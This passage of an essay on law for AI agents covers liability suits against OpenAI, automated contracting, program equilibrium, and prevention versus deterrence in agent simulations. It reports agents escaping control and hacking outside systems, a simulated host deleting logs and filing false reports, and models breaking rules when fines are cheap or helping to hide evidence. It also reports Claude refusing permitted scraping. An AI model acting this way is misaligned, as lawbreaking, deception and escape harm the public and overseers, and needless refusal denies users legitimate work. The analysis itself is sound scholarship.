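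California's complaint challenges OpenAI's own decisions and does not depend on agency law. No customer had told the models to attack anyone, so there was no grant of authority to interpret. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards while testing them, used a flawed test environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It argues that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and says the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

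Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejecting "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI told Wells that it had improved safety since the summer. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. That accusation matters for foreseeability because much of the evidence about what OpenAI knew is in the company's own records.

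Florida had already taken a different route in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. The suit claims negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, and seeks both damages and penalties (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A ruling on the strict liability claim could help show whether American courts will make AI developers pay without proof of carelessness, although the case concerns a chatbot, not a trading agent.

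The court had not ruled on any of the allegations in California's complaint when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered the case on 23 November. Even if California wins, civil penalties would go to the government and an injunction would restrain future testing, but the organisations whose systems the agents entered would need their own claims to recover their losses.

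## Contracts made between programs

The organisations that OpenAI's models broke into had not agreed to anything, but most trade between AI agents begins with an agreement. Disputes are likely to be about whether that agreement binds anyone and on what terms. When people make contracts, courts settle such questions partly by asking what each side intended, knew or believed, but two programs can complete a deal without either owner being aware of it at the time.

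### Agreement without a human mind

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance that matches it, an intention to be legally bound, and terms certain enough for a court to enforce. English and American law generally also require each side to give something in exchange. In the bicycle sale, Rowan's advertisement only invited offers. Each price the agents named was an offer that replaced the one before, until Rowan's agent accepted $65.

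Courts judge whether parties intended to make a contract by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from their words and conduct. They pay little attention to private thoughts, so a seller who appeared serious cannot escape a sale by proving that it was a joke. The same approach lets machines make contracts, even though intention might seem difficult for software to satisfy. In an English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made an offer by keeping the machine ready to take money, so no employee had to know about the customer.

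The Uniform Law Commission drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every U.S. state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. According to the official comments, the intention a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine. The drafters were thinking of software that stays within preset instructions, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt.

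Under section 10 of the Act, an individual who presses the wrong key while dealing with a program can sometimes withdraw from the contract, if the program offered no way to prevent or correct the error. A business whose own program makes a bad deal with another program has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers newer software, including "non-deterministic" systems such as language models, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 6 gives the same protection to terms written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing data, such as a market price.

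Article 7 attributes each automated action to a person. If the parties have not agreed on a method for doing this, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. Relevant factors include who controls the system's settings and who benefits from the action. In the office market, Anthropic controlled the agents on both sides, but Celine and Rowan used them to trade and stood to benefit, so the $65 bargain would probably be attributed to them. The article does not change the rules on authority to bind a principal.

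Article 8, which countries may leave out, lets an owner disown some of a program's unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action that the owner could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the owner did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule. Some negotiators considered the article unnecessary and feared it would interfere with national contract law. It also departs from UNCITRAL's usual aim of applying the same law to automated and human contracts.

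### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The best-known decision on a mistake between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. On 19 April 2017 several programs interacted badly:

1. Quoine's staff had changed some passwords without updating the program that normally supplied the platform with offers. The program lost its access to outside prices, and most offers disappeared.
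2. B2C2's software usually worked out its prices from the other offers on the platform. With too few left, it used a fallback that its programmer had set in advance, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the fallback was about 250 times too high.
3. The platform's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.
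4. The best price available was B2C2's. The customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the trades had never bound the customers, because they rested on a mistake.

In contracts between people, a party that makes a serious mistake about the terms can escape the contract if the other side knew of the mistake and took advantage of it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant the same price per piece, which made the skins about two-thirds cheaper. The buyer must have realised this was a mistake, so the court did not hold the seller to the bargain. In the Singapore case, no person on either side had looked at the price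 before the trades took place.

According to Kingsley Napley, a law firm, the trial court accepted that the customers honestly believed the platform had safeguards against such trades. It then decided that the knowledge that counted on B2C2's side was the programmer's. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four appeal judges also looked to the programmer and held Quoine liable. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether the programmer acted to exploit that mistake.

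B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the programmer's knowledge mattered because he had set the parameters that bound the algorithm. He had chosen the fallback to protect the firm when market data ran out, and the courts did not find that he had meant to profit from a malfunction. The majority also considered that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would operate, rather than about the terms of a contract.

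The appeal court extended the period over which the programmer's state of mind counts. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* points out that the trial judge had considered it only at the time the software was written, while the appeal judges considered it up to the moment of contract. A programmer who sets an innocent fallback, later learns that the platform is broken and leaves the software running to profit from it could therefore fail the test.

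Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have judged the trades by what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of them. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. In his view, computers should make trade faster without removing the remedy that people would have for an obvious mistake.

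The majority's approach is more predictable, which matters because a trader who has been paid may already have spent the money. It also gives owners less opportunity to search their records for a way out of losing deals. A price 250 times the market rate is clearly a mistake, but the hare skins were mispriced by a factor of only about three, and a price 20% below the market may just be a bargain. However, B2C2 kept a windfall that a human trader who had watched the offer go through would probably have had to return, so the rule gives some advantage to firms that have nobody monitoring their trades.

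### When nobody wrote the price

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent should offer Priya's lamp shop 1,000 lamps at $60 each but misplaces the decimal point and offers them at 60 cents each. Priya's agent, which runs on a language model, accepts within a second. She now owes $600 for lamps worth $60,000.

It is unclear who the programmer is here. The developer trained the model but has never heard of the wholesaler. Priya told the agent to make money and did not mention lamps. Neither chose the price or could have known that this offer would appear. If the court looks for a person who knew, it will find nobody, and the wholesaler must deliver $60,000 of lamps for $600. The test was designed for software whose author fixes its responses in advance, and it almost automatically protects the owner of software that generates its responses as it runs.

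A court could instead extend to software the agency rule that principals are treated as knowing what their agents know. If Priya's agent had logged that the price was a hundredth of the usual one and recommended buying quickly, the log would be good evidence against her. But Mik warns that the rule might also treat users as knowing whatever their AI could reasonably have inferred. A capable model could infer a great deal, so Priya might lose deals over errors that no human buyer would have spotted.

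The three main approaches would treat the wholesaler as follows:

| Approach | What the court examines | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine* | What the programmer knew and intended | The wholesaler must deliver |
| Lord Mance's dissent | What a reasonable trader would have thought | The wholesaler escapes |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | What the wholesaler could have expected, and what Priya should have known | The wholesaler probably escapes |

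Lord Mance's question suits language models better because a court can answer it without identifying an author. A judge can compare 60 cents with $60 without knowing how either agent works. Article 8 applies a similar test to Priya, since it covers what she should have known as well as what she knew.

The weak point of Article 8 is its first condition. Priya could argue that the wholesaler should have expected an occasional wrong price, because language models are known to make mistakes. Blycha and colleagues make a similar argument about accidents, where it helps the victim, but here it would leave the wholesaler without a remedy. UNCITRAL focuses on the particular action and the circumstances at the time, which allows a court to reject Priya's argument. Its working group considered a general rule for establishing a state of mind when software acts, perhaps from the system's design and the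 circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

### Whether a bot can be deceived

Fraud raises the same problem in criminal law, because deceiving people ordinarily means making them believe something false. The problem arose in the American prosecution of two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who in April 2023 made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The prosecutors called it a bait-and-switch that lured the bots into a trap, while the defence called it a legitimate trading strategy.

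The brothers argued that they had no fair notice that the wire fraud law covered such conduct, but the court refused to dismiss the charges in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reports that the court wanted more facts first. A jury could not agree on a verdict that November. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men, ruling that the prosecution had not proved any material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement important enough to influence the victim's decision. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal of this kind.

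According to Toon's *Code is Law* (2026), Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the "spirit" of the software's design. But she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", without the safeguards of a regulated market. She also limited her ruling to the charges before her, saying she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral" or whether it violated other criminal laws (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*).

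Clarke found that the brothers' transactions contained no misrepresentation, so the case failed before it mattered whether the victim was a bot. The acquittal therefore does not show that defrauding a bot is impossible. English law addresses that question in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a false representation can count even if someone submits it to a machine and no human sees it.

Misrepresentation is easier to identify when agents use language models. Trading bots on a blockchain respond to transactions, and whether a transaction counts as a statement is debatable. Priya's agent, however, reads product descriptions in English. If a seller falsely told it that a lamp had passed a safety test, the misrepresentation would be explicit, and the Peraire-Bueno ruling would do little to help the seller.

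Both cases also depended on whether there were written rules. The court enforced Quoine's own terms against it. Ethereum had no written terms, and Clarke declined to create a duty from its users' expectations of one another. A marketplace for AI agents could avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing rules on mistaken prices and misleading conduct before trading starts, although no set of rules would cover everything.

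### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything and providing for unlikely events is not worth the effort. Some important facts, such as how hard someone tried, are also difficult to prove to a judge.

The bicycle sale has plenty of gaps. For example, the agents didn't say who bears the loss if a thief takes the bike after they agree on $65 but before Rowan collects it. By default under American sales law, when the seller is not a merchant, the loss falls on the buyer only after the seller has made the goods available. If Celine had not yet done so, she would bear the loss. Other defaults supply a reasonable price or delivery time when the parties haven't set one.

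Courts also use the customs of a trade to fill gaps in contracts. In *Smith v Wilson*, an English case of 1832, a lease referred to a thousand rabbits, and the court accepted evidence that by local custom this meant 1,200. Two neighbours would have known the custom without discussing it, but an AI agent would know it only if it appeared in the agent's training data or in something else the agent had read.

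Most gaps in contracts never reach a court, because people fill them from shared norms. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, gives the example of a worker who has agreed to carry boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract contains nothing about vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. The robot's reward is also an incomplete contract, but unlike the worker's, it comes without the surrounding norms and law. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some ability to learn and apply such implied terms.

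Unlike that robot, many language models would avoid the vase without a specific instruction, because their training text is full of human norms. But a trade between agents involves several incomplete agreements at once. Rowan's instructions to his agent, Celine's instructions to hers, and the bargain between the agents all have different gaps. The two agents may also fill the same gap differently, each in favour of its own side. Hadfield and Koh leave open when an agent should fill a gap itself and when it should defer to a person. Asking a person about every gap would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

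Courts can do little to settle what a contract implies when the trade is small. The average x402 payment is about 32 cents, and nobody would hire a lawyer over that amount. Common default terms would therefore have to be part of the marketplace's rules or the agents' own design.

Contracts written in code can still have gaps. A program does something in every situation, even if it only stops with an error, but its programmer may not have considered that situation. B2C2's fallback price of 10 bitcoin and the platform's rule to buy at the best price available both filled gaps of this kind, and each was sensible by itself. UNCITRAL notes that code often carries out a contract whose terms are elsewhere, and its Model Law leaves the ordinary rules of interpretation in place. A judge can therefore find that a program's actions breached the contract even though the program ran exactly as written.

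### Programs that read each other

Software can also make a kind of commitment that people cannot. When a person promises to cooperate, nobody can inspect their mind to check, but a program can sometimes show its source code to another program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the consequences in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

Suppose two agents that will never meet again agree to swap datasets. A good dataset costs its sender $20 to prepare and is worth $50 to the receiver. Junk costs nothing and is worth nothing. Each agent must send its data before seeing the other's. The table shows what one agent gains:

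| | The other sends good data | The other sends junk |
|---|---|---|
| It sends good data | $30 | −$20 |
| It sends junk | $50 | $0 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Sending junk pays $20 more whatever the other agent does, so two self-interested agents both send junk and gain nothing, although they could have had $30 each. People usually escape the dilemma by dealing with each other repeatedly or by making a contract that a court will enforce.

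In Tennenholtz's version, each owner submits a program that receives the text of the other owner's program before it acts. Suppose both owners submit a program that sends good data if the other program's text is identical to its own, and junk otherwise. The texts match, so each owner gains $30. An owner who switched to any other program would receive junk and gain at most $0, so the pair is an equilibrium without a court or a second meeting. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome of a one-shot game that gives each player at least what that player could secure against hostile opponents.

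The outcome is possible but not certain. If both owners submit a program that always sends junk, neither gains by switching, so that is an equilibrium too. Matching texts is also very fragile. An extra space would make two otherwise identical programs send each other junk, and programs that firms wrote separately would never match.

A program could instead simulate the other and copy its choice. But two programs that simulate each other would never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this with randomness. Suppose each program sends good data immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both send good data. Against a program that always sends junk, such a program sends good data only 5% of the time and loses $1 on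 average. The program that sends junk makes $2.50 on average, far less than the $30 it could make by cooperating.

In practice, each owner needs proof that the other will run the program they showed and not a different one. Special hardware can certify what code a computer is running, but both sides must then trust the hardware's maker, so they still depend on an outside institution. The simulation method also fails if an agent can tell a simulation from a real deal, since it could then cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the deal.

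Language models are poorly suited to this kind of inspection because nobody can reliably predict from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation. Owners would also have to show their agents' instructions and memories, which could cost them money. If Rowan's agent had revealed that he would pay up to $70 for the bike, Celine's agent would have had little reason to accept $65.

A narrower, more practical version is for the owners to have both datasets sent to a short program that they can both read, instead of reading each other's agents. The program either releases both datasets at the same moment or returns them. This prevents one side from taking the data and sending nothing, but either side can still send junk unless the program can test quality. A test that checks the file's size and format will pass a well-formatted file of invented numbers.

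## Punishing agents compared with preventing the act

The program that releases two datasets at the same moment stops either side from taking the data and sending nothing. This is prevention, which makes an act impossible or refuses it before it takes effect. A court handles the same fraud through deterrence, which discourages an act by punishing it afterwards, in this case by making the guilty side pay. Human law relies heavily on deterrence because the police cannot check everything people do. An AI agent acts by sending requests to other software, so a marketplace or payment company can check each request before carrying it out.

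### When a penalty deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a calculation, in which a person who weighs costs against benefits breaks a rule only if it pays. On this account, a penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from the offence. (The condition for the dishonest grain merchant was a fuller version, which allowed for what the merchant owned and expected to earn.) Sending junk in the dataset swap saves $20, so if courts punish one cheat in five, the penalty must exceed $100.

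The chance of punishment, *p*, is the product of several other chances. If victims report half of all frauds, courts can prove 60% of the reports, and officials collect the penalty in two-thirds of the proven cases, then *p* is 0.2. Persuading every victim to report would help as much as doubling the penalty.

Like the merchant's fine, a punishment for an AI agent works only if the agent still exists when the punishment arrives, remembers it or hears of it in advance, and has something to lose. The agent must also change its behaviour in response, and one that meets the other conditions may keep offending because its instructions reward the offence. The owner's liability can help when some of these conditions are not met, but only if penalising the owner changes how the agent behaves.

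### Crime in a simulated town

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town, Emergence World, in which language models play the residents. The town had laws but no enforcement, and in the version run on xAI's model Grok, all ten residents died within four simulated days. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares prevention with deterrence in 79 runs of a smaller reconstruction of the town, called CoordX World.

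Ten Grok agents each took one turn per simulated hour for two or three days. They had 39 tools for activities such as working, talking and voting. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. From the second study on, intimidating someone earned 80 points of "Influence", which usually raised the offender's wages.

| Study | What followed an attempted crime | Average crimes per run |
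|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 12 |
| 1 | The system kept a signed record but did nothing else | 9 |
| 1 | The system refused the request | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | 38 |
| 2 | Punishment, if witnesses proved a report | 53 |
| 2 | Punishment, if a signed record proved a report | 52 |
| 2 | The system refused the request | 0 |
| 3 | As in study 2 with witnesses, but victims could report from anywhere | 31 |
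| 3 | As in study 2 with signed records, but victims could report from anywhere | 24 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a request that the system refuses cannot become a crime, whatever the agent was trying to do. They confirm that the software worked but show little about the agents. The agents' reactions are more informative. In the first study, one agent, Anchor, kept trying and made 73 of the 87 attempts that the system refused. In a run where the system allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching. A rule that blocks only the most common harm may therefore shift agents towards another. Prevention also did not make the town prosper. In one crime-free run, seven of the ten agents ran out of energy and died.

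The second study recorded more crimes with punishment than without it, but it barely tested deterrence because *p* was so low. Victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and they reported only 16% of crimes in the witness version and 4% in the signed-record version. In the third study, victims could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes.

In the third study, the signed record proved 36 of 39 reports (92%), while witnesses proved 21 of 50 (42%). This gap largely reflects how the study was set up. Hyland-Wood and colleagues set the chance of witness proof in advance from police clearance rates in New South Wales, where the rate for intimidation was 48.6%. By design, the signed record proved every report of a real crime, and the other three reports matched no crime.

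Punished agents soon offended again, with a median of one simulated hour (a single turn) between a sanction and the same agent's next crime. Nearly all of these cases involved Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. Anchor's profile, which came from Emergence World, included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning, Anchor treated a report to the police as more conflict. Anchor continued to exist after being punished and could read about its punishment, but it did not change its behavior.

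Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the agents' behaviour depended more on their prompts and profiles than on consequences, but their own arithmetic weakens this conclusion. An offender gained 80 points from intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with signed records and about 34 with witnesses. Both were below the 80-point gain, so an agent that maximised its expected points would also have reoffended. A penalty of 250 would have made intimidation unprofitable where proof was certain, and would have better tested whether Anchor could be deterred.

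The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the witness version and 11 in the signed-record version. Some of them may have responded to the higher risk. But their prompts also told them that the system would always prove a reported crime, and that statement may have influenced them more than the proof itself did.

All the agents ran on one model, and results varied widely between runs with identical rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the record system they tested. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. This limits selective reporting but does not correct for a penalty that was too small.

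### A host that cheats

Prevention requires someone to run the check, and in the first three studies a single honest system ran it. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations, and the organisation that included Anchor hosted the town. While the host was honest, no agent committed a crime.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then programmed the host to cheat. It allowed its own agents' crimes, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against other organisations' agents. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which led to an innocent agent being punished.

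The alternative was a shared record, in which each organisation ran its own check and an act took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it. A report needed confirmation from every organisation except the accused agent's. Under this arrangement, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions, because the honest organisations refused to accept the criminal acts or confirm the false reports.

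The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. Those in the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. No agent proposed expelling a member of the host's organisation. People often leave a market when they discover that its operator is dishonest, which gives operators a reason to stay honest. An operator whose market serves AI agents may not face that pressure unless the agents' owners are watching.

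Shared checking lets an organisation veto a rival's lawful trade as well as a crime. The study did not test this weakness, since the cheating host never tried such a veto. The agents in the study also had no way to attack the record software.

### Eight institutions in one market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared a wider range of institutions in a simulated market. Each of 18 agents could produce one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to produce and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it, so a one-for-one swap left each agent better off by 2. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to care only about their own gain.

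The market ran for 200 rounds. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, Ng and Shen added simple programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table gives the average gain of an honest agent over the whole period.

| Institution | How it worked | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Two agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that delivered both sides' goods | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents could cut links with cheats and ask for new partners | 1,352 |
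| Automatic regulator | The system detected repeated cheating and responded with warnings, fines and suspension | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents could talk but had no formal institution | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents could sign a contract with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | The system published a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim paid 1 to complain; a guilty defendant paid 5, and the victim received 3 | 852 |
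| Costly sanctions | An agent could spend 1 to make another agent lose 3 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing fraud works better than punishing it. The top and bottom of the table fit this conclusion, but the automatic regulator fits it less well. It relied largely on fines, yet honest agents did slightly better with it than with communication alone. Unlike the court and the costly sanctions, it did not require victims to spend anything. The difference may be due to chance, however, because Ng and Shen ran each institution only once.

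Suppose a cheat keeps a unit that it promised to deliver and can trade it for goods worth 3. Under the deterrence condition, the court's penalty of 5 deters the cheat only if *p* × 5 > 3, so *p* must exceed 0.6. (If the cheat cannot trade the unit again, it has saved at most the production cost of 1, and *p* need only exceed 0.2.) Fraud was easy to prove because the court checked complaints against a public record of trades, so deterrence depended on whether victims complained about more than 60% of frauds.

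A victim with a genuine complaint paid a fee of 1 and received 3, so complaining was worthwhile, but the agents rarely did it. Ng and Shen attribute this to the fee and to a fine of 2 for invalid complaints. That may explain why the court was ineffective, but not why the market did so much worse with a court than with no institution. The gap appeared in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived, when honest agents gained 206 with the court and 318 with communication alone. Perhaps the prospect of disputes made the agents wary of trading, or that run was unlucky.

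Ng and Shen added programs that cheated regardless of the consequences, so no penalty could have reformed them. An institution could only help honest traders avoid these programs or trade with them safely, which favoured mediation. The experiment is therefore a poor test of deterrence against agents that respond to incentives.

Mediation was also free to use. When both sides chose it, neither could cheat, and an agent that had intended to deliver gave up nothing. The agents used it for about 58% of their trades. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market, the strongest attack reduced honest agents' gains, but trade did not collapse.

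Contracts also carried a penalty, but they cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents had to propose, review, sign and deliver on each contract, which gave them several chances to drop out. They rejected 723 of the 4,817 proposed contracts and let another 725 expire. Ng and Shen suggest that agents saw the penalty clause as a risk, and that those that would have delivered anyway gained little from it.

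The surviving contracts were not very reliable either, with one side breaking 708 of the 3,330 that came due. A fixed penalty of 6 outweighs the gain from withholding one unit worth 3, but not the gain of 9 from withholding three. Still, honest agents' gains were only 7% lower than with communication alone, so the number of trades is a poor measure of how well the market worked.

### Why other experiments favour penalties

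Contracts were much more successful in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four games where each player gains by letting the others down. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average score was 0.07 without any institution, 0.70 with mediation and 0.80 with contracts. Mediation scored lower than contracts partly because two of the weaker models often failed to hand their decisions to the mediator. When the researchers simulated a population in which better-performing models replaced the others, both institutions brought cooperation close to 1.

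Every player first proposed a contract, and the players voted on which one to use. The chosen contract took effect only if all of them accepted it, and payments were then automatic. In the dataset swap, for example, a contract could require an agent that received good data but sent junk to pay the other agent $30. That agent would then earn $20 instead of $50, less than the $30 from honest exchange. An agent that sent good data and received junk would end up with $10, rather than the $0 it would get by sending junk too. Sending good data would therefore earn an agent more whatever the other one did.

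This contract is deterrence with *p* equal to 1. The penalty of $30 exceeds the $20 gain from cheating, and the offender cannot disappear before paying. *CoopEval* also told the models to maximise their points, so they had a reason to respond. Contracts succeeded there, which is good evidence that penalties can influence language models when these conditions hold.

The marketplace also differed in that its agents already traded extensively without formal institutions, so a contract delayed many exchanges that would have succeeded anyway. Tewolde and colleagues chose games in which nearly all the models cheated unless something stopped them, so a contract could help far more.

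Someone usually has to pay for punishment, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would. Seven agents could choose between a group without sanctions and one in which a member could spend a token to take three from another member or give another member one. In each of 15 rounds, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

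If all seven agents belong to the same group, one that contributes nothing saves 20 tokens but loses its share of what those tokens would have produced, for a net gain of about 15. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, which is enough to make free-riding unprofitable. But each agent would prefer the others to pay for the punishment.

The models behaved very differently. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, contributed 5.4 and chose that group only 28% of the time. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may not differ in this way, since *CoopEval* found that newer models acted selfishly with or without such reasoning.

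People in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. DeepSeek-V3 punished about once for every twenty rewards. Ng and Shen used the same model in their market, where the costly sanctions allowed agents to punish but not to reward. The model's tendency not to punish, along with agents leaving the expense to others, may therefore help explain why the institution performed so badly.

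The most favourable result for deterrence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*. They gave a language model 10,000 profiles of imaginary people, with details such as age, income and education, and asked whether each would commit a crime in a given situation. The profiles also described how severely the law punished the crime, on a scale from 0 to 5. In the country they report in most detail, theft, assault and prostitution fell to zero once the described severity reached level 3, "serious consequences likely".

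In this experiment, the model predicted what a person with a job, a body and years of freedom to lose would do. Each profile made a single decision, and nobody imposed a punishment. The experiment suggests that models have learned how people respond to threats, but it provides much less evidence about whether an agent trading on its own account would respond the same way, particularly after a penalty that left it able to continue.

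In a smaller, more commercial simulation from the same study, an agent ran a company with three workers and tried to maximise its profit. When new laws raised the fines for one form of exploitation, the company switched to another that the laws did not yet cover. It responded to the penalties, but the harm moved elsewhere, as it had with the quotas in CoordX World.

Stating a penalty can even reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose an office supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Ten of the models always obeyed the rule when the prompt mentioned no penalty. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for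 Gemma 4.

The fine equalled the saving, so breaking the rule was profitable unless an audit was certain. Some models seem to have treated the rule as binding until they had the figures to calculate whether obeying it was worthwhile. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. But five of the twelve models did not change their behaviour, so a penalty that works on one model may be useless or harmful with another.

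### Agents built to obey the law

The models that kept choosing certified suppliers suggest a third approach, building agents that obey the law whether or not doing so is profitable. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, proposes this for high-stakes uses, especially in government. A law-following agent serves its principal loyally but refuses to break the law for them.

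The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when doing so benefits their principals. A henchman would avoid pointless risks, as a drug smuggler does by keeping to the speed limit. Like Holmes's "bad man", but on its principal's behalf, it would apply the deterrence condition and break the law whenever *p* was low enough.

Under the proposal, the law would impose duties on agents without giving them rights, so they would not have to become legal persons. Programmers would not have to translate every statute into code, because language models can read laws and court decisions directly. Agents could take some legal risks, since the law is often unclear. The article does not settle which laws they should follow, but gives priority to basic ones, such as the core of criminal law.

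Fines and damages could still discourage people from making or using henchmen, but they offer weaker protection where officials have legal immunity. For these cases, *Law-Following AI* suggests requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent to show first that it follows the law. The requirement matters because there would be demand for henchmen. A customer may prefer an agent that breaks the law in minor ways, and a developer that refuses to supply one may lose business.

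Current agents do not follow the law reliably. In the experiment in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive ordered agents to help cover up fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 obeyed in all ten runs and Grok-4 in half of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put completing their task ahead of copyright law.

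Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested a more ordinary kind of rule in *ScrapeBench*, website bans on automated copying. They asked six models to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites whose terms or crawler instructions prohibited it. Given only the request, five of the six almost always went ahead. When the prompt included the website's rules and a strong legal warning, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rules in about 86% of cases but Qwen3 Max in only 14%. The 180 human participants followed the rules at rates similar to the agents'.

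An agent can also be too cautious. When Imperial and colleagues told Claude to ignore a website's rules, it refused 99.7% of the time on websites that prohibited copying and 98.5% of the time on 269 websites that did not. Claude seems to have reacted to the suspicious instruction without checking what each website allowed.

An agent that follows the law protects other people only if they can tell that it follows the law. Celine cannot inspect how a developer trained Rowan's agent, and Rowan could replace it with a henchman after it passed a test. A check by the marketplace does not depend on the agent's character, which is an advantage when the two sides have different owners.

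### The cost of prevention

The marketplace's check relies on a rule that someone wrote in advance, and simple rules cannot be used to tell whether a permitted message is misleading. The agents in CoordX World could still insult and deceive each other, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how often they did.

Rules fixed in advance also block justified exceptions. In *Ploof v Putnam*, a Vermont case of 1908, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity could justify using the dock without permission. An automatic barrier against trespassers would have kept the family out too, and a later judgment in their favour would not have saved the boat. The rule that made CoordX World free of crime would similarly have blocked a punch in self-defence.

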